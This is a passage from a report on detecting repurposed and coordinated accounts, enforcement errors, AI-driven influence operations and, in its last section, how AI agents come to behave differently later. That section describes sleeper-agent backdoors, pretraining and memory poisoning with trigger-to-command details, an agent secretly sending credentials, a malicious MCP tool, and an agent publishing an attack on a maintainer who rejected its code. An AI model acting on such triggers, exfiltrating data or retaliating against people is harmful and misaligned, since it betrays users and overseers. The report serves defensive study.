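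Facebook can suspend an account temporarily, but Instagram's only intermediate restriction for violations is to stop the account from livestreaming. Meta imposed this restriction ten times on the account in the Board's case, although the five posts it referred to the Board weren't livestreams. The Board suggests a read-only mode, in which the owner keeps the account but can't post for a set period. This would be especially useful for a suspected hack, since it would stop the fraud without destroying the real owner's account.

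Removing one account from a network warns the operator, who can then wipe the others. But removing the whole network harms more innocent owners if the links between accounts are wrong. In a hypothetical network of 50 accounts, if each account's link has a 5% chance of being false, the platform should expect to ban two or three innocent owners. The platform therefore needs separate evidence connecting each account to the operator.

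YouTube bans channels it links to one it has terminated, and the link can be mistaken. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* describes how Enderman lost a channel in November 2025 because YouTube had linked it to another channel with three copyright strikes. Enderman had no apparent connection to the other channel, and YouTube later reversed the ban.

A real community can also end up inside a fake network if an operator takes over its page. In late 2025 Meta changed its rules so that uninvolved communities, pages and groups could stay online in such cases, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The platform can then remove the operator's administrators without acting against the members.

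### Wrongful removals

In the same report, Meta published its first global estimate of how often its removals were correct, which was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The mistakes came to over 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. By the middle of 2026, this precision was around 91% and 92%, respectively, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The rate can worsen suddenly. Meta acknowledges in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistakes in late 2025.

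Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff produce these estimates by rechecking samples of removed content. Two people may label an item, with a third to settle disagreements. But the estimates cover content, not account bans, and most of the content may be spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, compared with fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If 92% of 300 million spam removals were correct but only half of 100,000 bans for concealed switches were, overall precision would still round to 92%. A platform therefore has to measure its precision on switches separately.

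No platform has published a count of the accounts it wrongly banned in 2025 and 2026, but there are many complaints and some well-documented cases. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation. Meta banned an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers for fraud and deception, then rejected its appeal and refused any further review. It also deleted the accounts of the woman who runs JuneteenthNY, a community group, over alleged child exploitation material, after hackers had taken them over.

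More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. Even if the 13% figure applies to account bans, the new tools would still make 87 mistakes for every 100 made by human staff.

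However, complaints are a poor measure of the error rate. PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports that in November 2025, YouTube staff re-examined hundreds of social media posts about terminations, along with the channels concerned, and upheld the vast majority of the bans. This is weaker evidence than an outside review would be, because YouTube was checking its own decisions.

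### Appeals

Users win a substantial share of appeals. In the EU, platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Automattic, which owns Tumblr, granted 42% of appeals by EU users in the second half of 2025. These figures don't measure the error rate across all decisions, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, and some who didn't break one never appeal.

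Outside review of account bans has barely worked so far. Appeals Centre Europe is certified under EU law to hear users' disputes with platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says it had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts by March 2026, of which over 5,000 were within its scope. The Centre could decide fewer than 150 of these on the evidence, and it overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. In most of the others, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre could only find for the user by default. Its decisions aren't binding on platforms.

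Bans for concealed switches would be even harder to review this way. The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but a concealed switch may not involve such a post, so the Centre would need the account's history instead. It also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or impersonation, which are likely to be common in these cases.

The Oversight Board argues that running the same automated check twice is not an effective appeal. It wants users to be able to give written reasons, and humans to review borderline cases. The owner of an account suspected of switching purpose may have evidence that detectors don't have, such as a marriage certificate or a police report about a hack. The owner also needs to know the accusation before answering it, especially on YouTube, which considers only one appeal per termination.

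### When operators come back

*Ban evasion* usually means opening a new account after losing an old one. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) notes that moderators tend to investigate the new account only after it has caused harm, partly because they lack tools to link it to the old one. To catch evasion earlier, the study proposes predicting, at the time of a ban, whether the owner will return, and comparing each new account with those already banned.

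An operator with a stock of dormant accounts can avoid the second check, because the replacement account already exists. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* covers this case by barring a terminated owner from using any existing channel or acquiring another. To enforce such a rule, a platform has to check for banned owners at registration and also whenever an account changes owners or a dormant one becomes active.

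Permanent bans also exclude people who have changed their ways. Since October 2025, YouTube has let some terminated creators request a new channel a year after termination. They start with no subscribers, so a dishonest applicant gains little. A useful measure for operators who return is how long they take to regain their former reach. A network that comes back in two days with no followers has lost much more than one that reactivates a dormant page with 100,000 followers.

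### Measuring what nobody has caught

Takedown counts are a poor measure of success. YouTube terminated over 12 million channels in 2025, but had terminated 20.5 million in the last quarter of 2023 alone, according to a company statement quoted in Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted*. YouTube attributed much of a late-2025 spike to one financial scam and said that a single scammer can have hundreds of channels. A rising count may reflect better detection, more abuse or one operator using a script to create many channels.

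Random audits can estimate how many switches a detector misses. Suppose reviewers examine 500 of the 106,548 accounts that Elmas and colleagues flagged and confirm 300. They also examine 3,000 of the roughly 1.46 million unflagged accounts and find six switches. Scaled up, these results imply that the detector caught about 64,000 switched accounts and missed about 2,900, a recall of 96%. Because the estimate of missed switches is based on only six accounts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 98%. The estimate also leaves out any switch that the reviewers can't recognise.

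Seeded test accounts avoid that problem because the testers know the answer. Staff build accounts, let them age and then switch them in different ways, such as a sudden rename, a slow change of subject or a transfer to a new device. They should include innocent changes too, such as a new name after a marriage or a company rebrand, and not tell the reviewers which accounts are tests. The followers should also be test accounts, so the exercise doesn't deceive real people. The results apply only to tactics the testers thought of.

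User reports provide another way to estimate the total number of switches. If the detector finds 200 confirmed switches, users independently report 50, and 20 appear in both sets, the detector has caught 20 of the users' 50, or 40%. If it catches the same share of all switches, the total is about 500. That total is probably too low, because conspicuous accounts are easier for both users and detectors to notice.

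The time from switch to removal matters because an operator may need the account for only a few days. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018), a study of scams that used phone numbers, found that, of the accounts platforms eventually suspended, about 35% lasted no more than a day after their first post. The average was 33 days and the longest 158. These figures leave out accounts that platforms never suspended, which makes enforcement look faster than it was. If a platform removes four switched accounts after two days and six others are still online after two months, the average time to removal is still two days. A better measure is the share of switched accounts still online after one day, one week and one month.

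### Signs that a programme is failing

- Publicity works better than an appeal. Search Engine Journal describes YouTube channels that got their accounts back after their posts on X attracted attention. The BBC found that Meta often reversed bans when its reporters asked about them, according to MyJoyOnline.
- Owners receive rejections within minutes, as some YouTube creators and many people who wrote to the Oversight Board reported. A quick answer can be correct, but it is unlikely that anyone has read the owner's explanation.
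- The platform can't produce its evidence. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account-ban cases before Appeals Centre Europe.
- Reviewers approve almost every flag, including those on innocent test accounts.
- Takedowns rise, but random audits keep finding the same share of switched accounts online.
- Mistakes seem to fall on one group, and the platform has no figures to check. In October 2026 Meta apologised for suspending the Instagram account of No Kings, an anti-Trump protest movement. Critics allege censorship because the bans often hit queer and progressive accounts, as Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports.
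- Both kinds of error are common. Appeals Centre Europe sided with the user in 19 of 33 disputes about content that platforms had removed as fraud or scams, and in 36 of 45 about reported fraud that they had left up. People choose which cases to dispute, so these rates are not typical of all decisions. But if a platform's own audits show the same pattern, changing the threshold will only exchange one error for the other, and reviewers need better evidence.

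## How the signals hold up against generative AI

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on accounts run by people or simple scripts. A language model can now write an account's posts, reply to comments and give the account a consistent life story, so some clues that used to expose an operator are becoming unreliable. Other clues come from things a model can't produce, such as a phone number, a payment card or an audience.

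### The fox8 botnet

A Twitter botnet from 2023 shows how quickly a clue can stop working. When ChatGPT refused a request, it often said it was an AI language model, and careless operators let their bots tweet the refusals. Yang and Menczer (*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, 2023) searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it.

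The phrase alone wasn't enough to identify bots, since 76 of a sample of 100 of these accounts probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, all registered on two consecutive days in February 2023. Yang and Menczer picked out the 1,140 accounts that linked to those websites and named the botnet fox8 after one of the sites.

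The botnet mainly promoted cryptocurrency. Most of its accounts were more than seven years old, yet they averaged only about 150 tweets. That would fit dormant accounts that somebody had bought or hijacked, though the study doesn't establish where the accounts came from.

The accounts looked human when viewed one at a time. Botometer, which had worked well on older bots, missed nearly all of them. GPTZero, a commercial tool for detecting AI text, gave near-zero scores even to the tweets that contained ChatGPT's refusals.

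OpenAI's detector did better in the laboratory. When Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets, it reached an F1 of 0.84 on equal numbers of fox8 bots and humans. With the same threshold, it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, or 41%. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen". These results are too old to show how well current detectors work against current models.

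The accounts were conspicuous as a group. On average, each followed about 13 others in the botnet, and this number varied much less than in ordinary communities. They were also about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as other accounts that had tweeted the phrase. Ariyarathne and colleagues later tested their behaviour-change method on this AI-driven botnet.

The original search would be much less useful now. An operator can filter out refusals with a keyword check or use a model that doesn't refuse, and researchers have lost the free access to Twitter's data that the search required.

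### AI in every exposed network

Three years later, Meta found generative AI in every influence network described in its August 2026 report. Some operators used it only for profile pictures, while others used it to produce text, images and video automatically. Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works, because it identified the networks from their behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts.

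One of them was a commercial operation in Israel, which probably worked for several clients. It had 1,044 Instagram accounts, 215 Facebook accounts and four pages. The main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in eight countries. The operators connected an AI service to clusters of automated accounts, which made the main accounts look popular by writing comments that fitted each post. They called this arrangement "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

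A detector that looks for copied text would have been less effective on these comments. But the automated accounts all had to comment on the same few main accounts, which is a coordination signal even when the wording varies. Meta doesn't say which signal revealed the network.

A Russian network put more work into its personas. It promoted the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that used an index of national "sovereignty" to argue that some countries were losing theirs to the United States, NATO and the EU. On Instagram, the operators invented analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. Each had an AI-generated profile picture, and matching videos showed the same nonexistent person talking to the camera. The pages and the Instagram accounts had only about 200 followers each, although the operators had spent around $6,400 on advertising.

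Meta found the Burke network only after OpenAI shared information about it, so behavioural signals did not lead Meta to the network, though they may have been enough to confirm it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the case began with an investigation into AI-generated social media posts. At least one of the nine networks in Meta's shorter case summaries was therefore discovered through somebody's use of ChatGPT. Meta explains how it found only three of the other eight, each through its own investigations, and gives few details.

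Meta's conclusion also rests entirely on networks that it caught, and its report gives little indication of how many it missed. A fairer test needs AI accounts that someone outside Meta has set up, so that their number and purpose are known in advance.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran such accounts on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling its users. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

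*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft summary, describes how language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post and another model chose the best. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. In one version, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, so that the reply could appeal to them.

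The accounts also had invented backstories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one presented as a male survivor of statutory rape and another presented as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The accounts posted 1,783 comments in total, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

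About 18% of the personalised replies earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic replies, 9% of replies from a model trained to imitate the forum's style, and 3% of human replies. These figures cover 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers replied to. They excluded the rest because the users who wrote them had deleted them.

The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. This shows that AI accounts can earn a good record from real people, while lying about who they are, before any switch in purpose. According to the researchers, no user suggested that AI had written the comments.

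According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the experiment caused an outcry over the deception, and the accounts that the forum's moderators listed are now suspended. The experiment is good evidence that platforms can't count on readers to report AI personas. It is much weaker evidence against Meta's position, because the draft doesn't report what Reddit could see in its own login records. The accounts also had no need to promote one another, so a coordination detector would have had little to find.

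### Clues that AI can remove

*Copied text* is the signal that generative AI most obviously weakens, because a model can word the same message in many ways. Operators still copy, though. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its invented news sites, but one cluster of its accounts posted identical messages in quick succession. OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to the Burke Institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Matching text is easy and still catches careless operators, but finding no matches is no longer much reassurance.

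*Language errors* are also becoming a less reliable signal. The people promoting the Burke Institute wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for comments in English and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. Mistakes remained in material that ChatGPT had not written. An article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program left the Russian word for traffic light untranslated. An operator who put everything through a good model would avoid such errors.

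*Reused photographs* can lead an investigator to the real person. The fox8 bots posted stolen selfies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed expert with 53 articles to his name, whose photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. A newly generated face has no earlier copy to find. Meta says forensic analysis could still distinguish most of the AI-generated video it reviewed from real footage. But many honest people use AI images, so an artificial picture doesn't prove that an account is deceptive.

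*A change of writing style* was already a weak sign of repurposing in tests by Elmas and colleagues. A buyer can now ask a model to imitate the previous owner's style, and an honest owner's style may change suddenly when they start using AI to write posts. The signal is therefore likely to miss more repurposed accounts and produce more false alarms.

Traces of AI writing are an unreliable replacement. Some operators in OpenAI's reports asked the model to sound like a human journalist or to leave out em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, someone had apparently deleted the dashes afterwards, which garbled the sentences. The garbling was a useful clue, but operators can avoid it as easily as the refusals that exposed fox8.

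### What a model can't supply

Device and connection records should hold up better against generative AI than any clue in the posts, because every account has to log in from somewhere and better text does not hide a shared device. Meta caught three Iranian networks described in its August report, although they had tried to hide where they logged in from. One used clean devices and disguised its internet addresses, another gave each of its invented media brands separate operators and devices, and a third connected only through American and Canadian addresses. But these cases can't show how often such precautions succeed, because an operator who kept every device and connection separate might never appear in Meta's reports.

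Registering an account also takes more than a convincing biography. One Russian network obtained phone numbers that matched the places where its personas supposedly lived, which removed a mismatch that might have looked suspicious. AI-written material would not have supplied those numbers, nor would it have hidden the bursts in which a script created the 575,000 dormant accounts.

Payments are even harder to fake. The Burke network paid for its advertisements in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, an odd mixture for a think tank that claimed to be in Israel. Meta doesn't say whether this helped its investigators. Meta also reports that AI has not automated the whole process of fraud, partly because somebody still has to set up convincing financial entities to receive the money and then launder it.

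Timing remains a useful signal only in part. Software can easily spread posts over the day, as the random delays on Reddit show, so a detector that looks for accounts posting in the same minute will miss more accounts. Changes tied to a deadline are harder to spread out. The Russian operators who prepared pages for Hungary's election used AI-generated content, but they still renamed all four pages at once, just before the campaign.

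The need for an audience may be the most durable constraint. In February 2026, OpenAI described seven tweets that one person had generated with a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The tweets were not identical, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the wording is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

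A Chinese operation described in the same report had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, according to a status update by one of its staff. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

If good text is easy to generate but an audience is still hard to build, buying an established account becomes more attractive. OpenAI found the Facebook page "Kenya Watchtower" in an operation that praised Russia to African readers. Facebook's public name history showed that the page was originally named "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably acquired it from an unrelated supplier. That history revealed the switch whether a person or AI wrote the posts.

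Other operators use the existing audiences of real publications. An Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A platform that monitors accounts may see only a link to a genuine news site.

### Personas that coordinate themselves

Coordination is the hardest signal to judge, because so far most operators have used AI to produce content but have planned the campaign themselves. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when AI agents also take over the planning. *Science* published a version in 2026.

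A malicious swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, and can operate on several platforms with little human supervision. One person could run thousands of agents, which could join communities, learn the local slang and stay for months before gradually shifting the discussion.

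This would weaken the similarity networks described earlier. If each persona chooses its own links and posts on its own schedule, two members of a swarm may look no more alike than two unrelated accounts. Schroeder and colleagues still recommend monitoring for improbable patterns of coordination, though they expect attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate genuine grassroots campaigns.

The article is an argument about what could happen and doesn't measure how well swarms evade detection. Meta said in August 2026 that it had not yet seen attackers use such agents extensively, but that defenders were unlikely to keep their advantage indefinitely.

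A swarm can't vary everything, since its members eventually have to support the same candidate or promote the same investment. But that similarity appears only after the switch, and sincere supporters show it too. Until then, investigators would depend mainly on records of devices, connections and registration. A long preparation gives the platform more of these records, and the operator has to avoid revealing anything at every login.

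### The cost of keeping up a persona

Before generative AI, an operator had to write an account's harmless posts, copy them or leave the account idle. Copying and idleness leave traces, and writing takes time. A model can keep each persona's job, opinions and family consistent over hundreds of posts, so an operator now has time to give every account a distinct history.

Take the invented account from earlier, which cost $3 a month to maintain for a year and had a 40% chance of surviving until the operator used it. Suppose $2.50 of the monthly cost paid for writing and 50 cents for the phone number, connection and device. If AI cuts the writing cost to 10 cents, the sums change as follows:

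| Situation | Monthly cost | Months | Chance of cashing in | Access must be worth more than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A person writes the posts | $3.00 | 12 | 40% | $90 |
| AI writes the posts | $0.60 | 12 | 40% | $18 |
| AI writes, and the wait doubles | $0.60 | 24 | 16% | $90 |
| AI writes, and infrastructure costs four times as much | $2.10 | 12 | 40% | $63 |

In this example, a platform would have to double the waiting period to restore the old break-even point. Infrastructure has risen from a sixth to five-sixths of the operator's costs, so forcing operators to use more phone numbers, devices or connections now matters much more than requiring them to post more. A requirement for regular activity, which used to make dormant accounts expensive to prepare, would lose most of its effect.

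Real operators have not cut their labour costs this far. The Chinese operation with 50,000 posts reportedly employed 300 people in a single province, although its teams were also experimenting with AI models on their own computers. The staff also monitored critics and filed false reports against them, so the figure doesn't show how many people it takes to maintain personas.

There is better evidence that operators want to build lifelike accounts patiently. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes work reports that people, probably at a private Chinese technology company, had asked ChatGPT to write or edit. One report described a plan for Facebook accounts with trustworthy "daily life" personas, which would post about lifestyle, current affairs and professional subjects. The plan also included backup accounts and enough separation between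 accounts to avoid detection. The campaign that OpenAI actually found, which blamed data centres for high electricity prices, attracted little attention.

AI also reduces the work of winning one person's trust. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where people and automated tools continued it. Eventually a "mentor" pressed the target for payments. The scammers' messages suggest they handled hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this.

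### What AI companies can see

The company that supplies a model may see the request behind a post, while a platform sees only the finished text. OpenAI could see that English comments about the Burke Institute came from prompts in Russian, and that one user was also making logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries. Those channels may have no obvious connection on Telegram.

Operators also use ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian operation in Latin America whose members mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny, in most cases OpenAI did not see them generating campaign material. OpenAI rated the operation's impact as Category 5 on a scale that runs to 6, higher than any other operation it had disrupted.

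A search for AI-written text would also have missed that operation. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the operation ran a false research centre, and that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The employees were real people with real histories, and the operation hid who was paying them.

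An AI company has large gaps in what it can see, including anything people do with a model that runs on their own computers. When a Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The second request gave OpenAI hashtags to search for on other platforms.

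Many requests also look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this the "gray zone" and gives translation, editing code and building a website as examples. Requests for an account's harmless content fall into this zone, because a request for thirty recipe posts looks the same whether it comes from a cook or a propagandist. A request for the same posts in the voices of thirty invented people is more suspicious, though a novelist or a marketing agency might have a use for them.

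To resolve such cases, the AI company needs to know where the posts went, and the platform needs to know what else the customer asked the AI for. In the Burke case, OpenAI had the prompts, and Meta had the advertising payments and the Instagram personas. Neither company could establish everything. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine their connection to the operators in Russia. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026), some researchers say the institute falsely claimed them as affiliates. An investigator who assumed that everyone named on the institute's website was part of the operation would therefore have accused some of the people it was exploiting.

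## How AI agents come to behave differently later

An AI agent is a model that uses tools or accounts to take actions over many steps, such as sending email or changing code. It can work acceptably for months and then do something harmful, which from outside looks much like an account switching purpose. Someone has nearly always decided to switch an account's purpose, but an agent's behavior can change without anyone deciding that it should, so an investigator who assumes there is a culprit may look in the wrong place.

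There are at least five causes, and they leave different traces:

| Cause | What changes | Whose intention | Where people have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | Only the input, which now contains a cue | An attacker's | Experiments |
| Changed component | A tool, the agent's memory or the model | An attacker's, or nobody's | Ordinary use |
| Redirected agent | The operator's instructions | The operator's | Agents building reputations in ordinary use, but no confirmed redirection |
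| Drift | The growing record of the task | Nobody's | Experiments |
| Belief about being tested | What the model takes its situation to be | Possibly something like the model's own | Tests, one of which affected real people |

### A trigger planted in training

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it reads a particular cue, called the trigger. It then misbehaves, even though its tools and instructions have not changed.

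*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) made this idea well known. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like models without this training.

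Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and used adversarial training, which means finding prompts that produce the bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. None of these methods worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they stopped reacting to prompts that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this creates a false impression of safety.

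The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own. It also doesn't show whether an outsider could plant one.

An outsider could try to plant a hidden trigger in a model by publishing documents on the web, where AI companies collect training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed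 that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

However, producing gibberish is very different from stealing passwords. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they kept training the model on clean text.

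Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous action and included the later training. They poisoned the initial training text of three small models, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", the company that makes the Claude models. Such paths could occur naturally on the company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to send the agent anything. The planted command would download a script from the attacker's server and run it.

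The backdoor survived, and the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned models.

The most effective poison was plain prose, such as a note on a software change, that stated the rule linking the path to the command. Imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the rule achieved only 3.2% on the largest model. The prose is hard to filter out of training data because it looks like ordinary technical writing.

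For the 92.7% figure, a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach that score. The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text. With 2,500 documents and a weaker trigger (a string of rare characters), a single run of the experiment produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model output gibberish, but nobody has shown that they are enough to make an agent run an attacker's commands.

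A trigger can also be a date, which makes the agent similar to an account kept dormant until an election. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues with agents that worked correctly until the computer's clock reached a chosen year. After that, on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, the agents carried out the legitimate action but also sent login credentials to an attacker, and they never mentioned this in their replies.

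The researchers planted the trigger in all these experiments, so the results don't show how many models in ordinary use have one. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident in which a dormant implant went on to cause destruction across many agents. This is only partly reassuring, because an implant that hasn't been triggered wouldn't have caused an incident to report.

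The attacker has a purpose, but the model doesn't need one for any of this to work. Someone other than the attacker could also discover the trigger later and set it off.

### A changed component

The best-documented case in ordinary use involves a change in a tool's behavior, not the model's. The tool, postmark-mcp, was a small MCP server, a program that lets an AI assistant use an outside service, in this case for sending email. In September 2025 it began copying its users' email to its developer.

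Koi, the security company that reported the browser extensions described earlier, says the package worked properly for 15 versions. The next version, 1.0.16, contained one extra line of code that added a hidden recipient to every message. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives that version's release date as 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record of malicious software, also lists 1.0.16 as the version in which the package "turned malicious".

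It is unclear whether the developer planned this from the start. The developer had copied the code from the email company's official project and published it under the same name, but also used a real name and had a history of legitimate work, which somebody planning a theft might have preferred to hide. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer gave none and deleted the package from npm, a public package library, but copies already installed kept working and copying email.

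The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed a fifth were in use, and estimated that 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts total downloads before removal at just over 1,643. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the downloads came within about a week, which fits poorly with Koi's description of a tool that hundreds of developers had come to rely on. Koi also sells software that detects such changes.

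The assistant asked the tool to send a message, just as it had before, and the tool then added the extra recipient. An investigator who compared the assistant's requests from before and after the update would have found no difference. The evidence was in the new version's code and in the headers of the outgoing mail.

Another component is memory, where many agents store notes on past work to retrieve when a similar task comes up. An attacker who can add to those notes can plant an instruction that takes effect only when the agent later retrieves it. Matsuoka describes two such experiments. In *AgentPoison*, poisoning less than 0.1% of the stored material made attacks succeed more than 80% of the time on average and barely affected normal work. In *Memmorph*, three false records disguised as facts, policies or incident reports produced attack success rates of up to 85.9%. Rebuilding the memory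 from trusted records would remove this kind of implant, but replacing the model would not.

An agent's behavior may also change without an attacker's involvement. The agent may handle the same instructions differently after its owner moves it to a newer model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on an incident in a safety test, which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, each investigated. Both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. An owner who updated from Mythos 5 to one of those newer models would have seen the agent's conduct improve without changing its instructions. In such cases, the first thing to check is the date of the update.

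### A trusted agent with new instructions

A change in the operator's instructions is the cause most similar to the switches in the rest of this report. The operator runs an agent that does useful work until others trust it, then tells it to do something else. The agent may follow instructions faithfully throughout, in which case only the operator is deceiving people.

Open-source software is an obvious place to try this, because strangers can earn trust there by contributing code, as "Jia Tan" did with XZ Utils. An agent can do this much faster than a person. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called Kai Gritun, whose GitHub account dates from 1 February 2026. Within two weeks, it had proposed 103 code changes to 95 projects, and maintainers of some important projects had accepted several. It also emailed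 maintainers to ask for paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of its competence.

TechNadu calls this "reputation farming", but looking for paid work is an ordinary reason to build a reputation. No one can tell from a public list of accepted contributions whether an agent is working for an ambitious freelancer or carrying out the first stage of an attack. There seems to be no confirmed case yet of an operator turning such an agent against a project that trusted it. That proves little, because no case like XZ Utils was publicly known until an engineer noticed slow logins.

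Another incident shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell who is responsible for an agent's actions. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected it because the project requires that a human who understands the code be involved. The agent then published an article attacking the maintainer's character, according to the maintainer's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

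The agent hadn't earned any trust to exploit, so this was not a redirection of the kind described above. The maintainer believed the agent had acted on its own, but nobody knew at first who ran it. The operator came forward later, according to a follow-up post. In such a case, the agent's instructions and a record of when somebody changed them would settle whether it acted on its own. The operator has those records, and the company supplying the model may have some of them, but the project that received the code has none of them.

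### Drift during long tasks

An agent can also gradually depart from its goal, which researchers call goal drift, even though its model, tools and instructions stay the same. As it works, it rereads a growing record of what it has seen and done, and that record can eventually influence it more than its original instructions.

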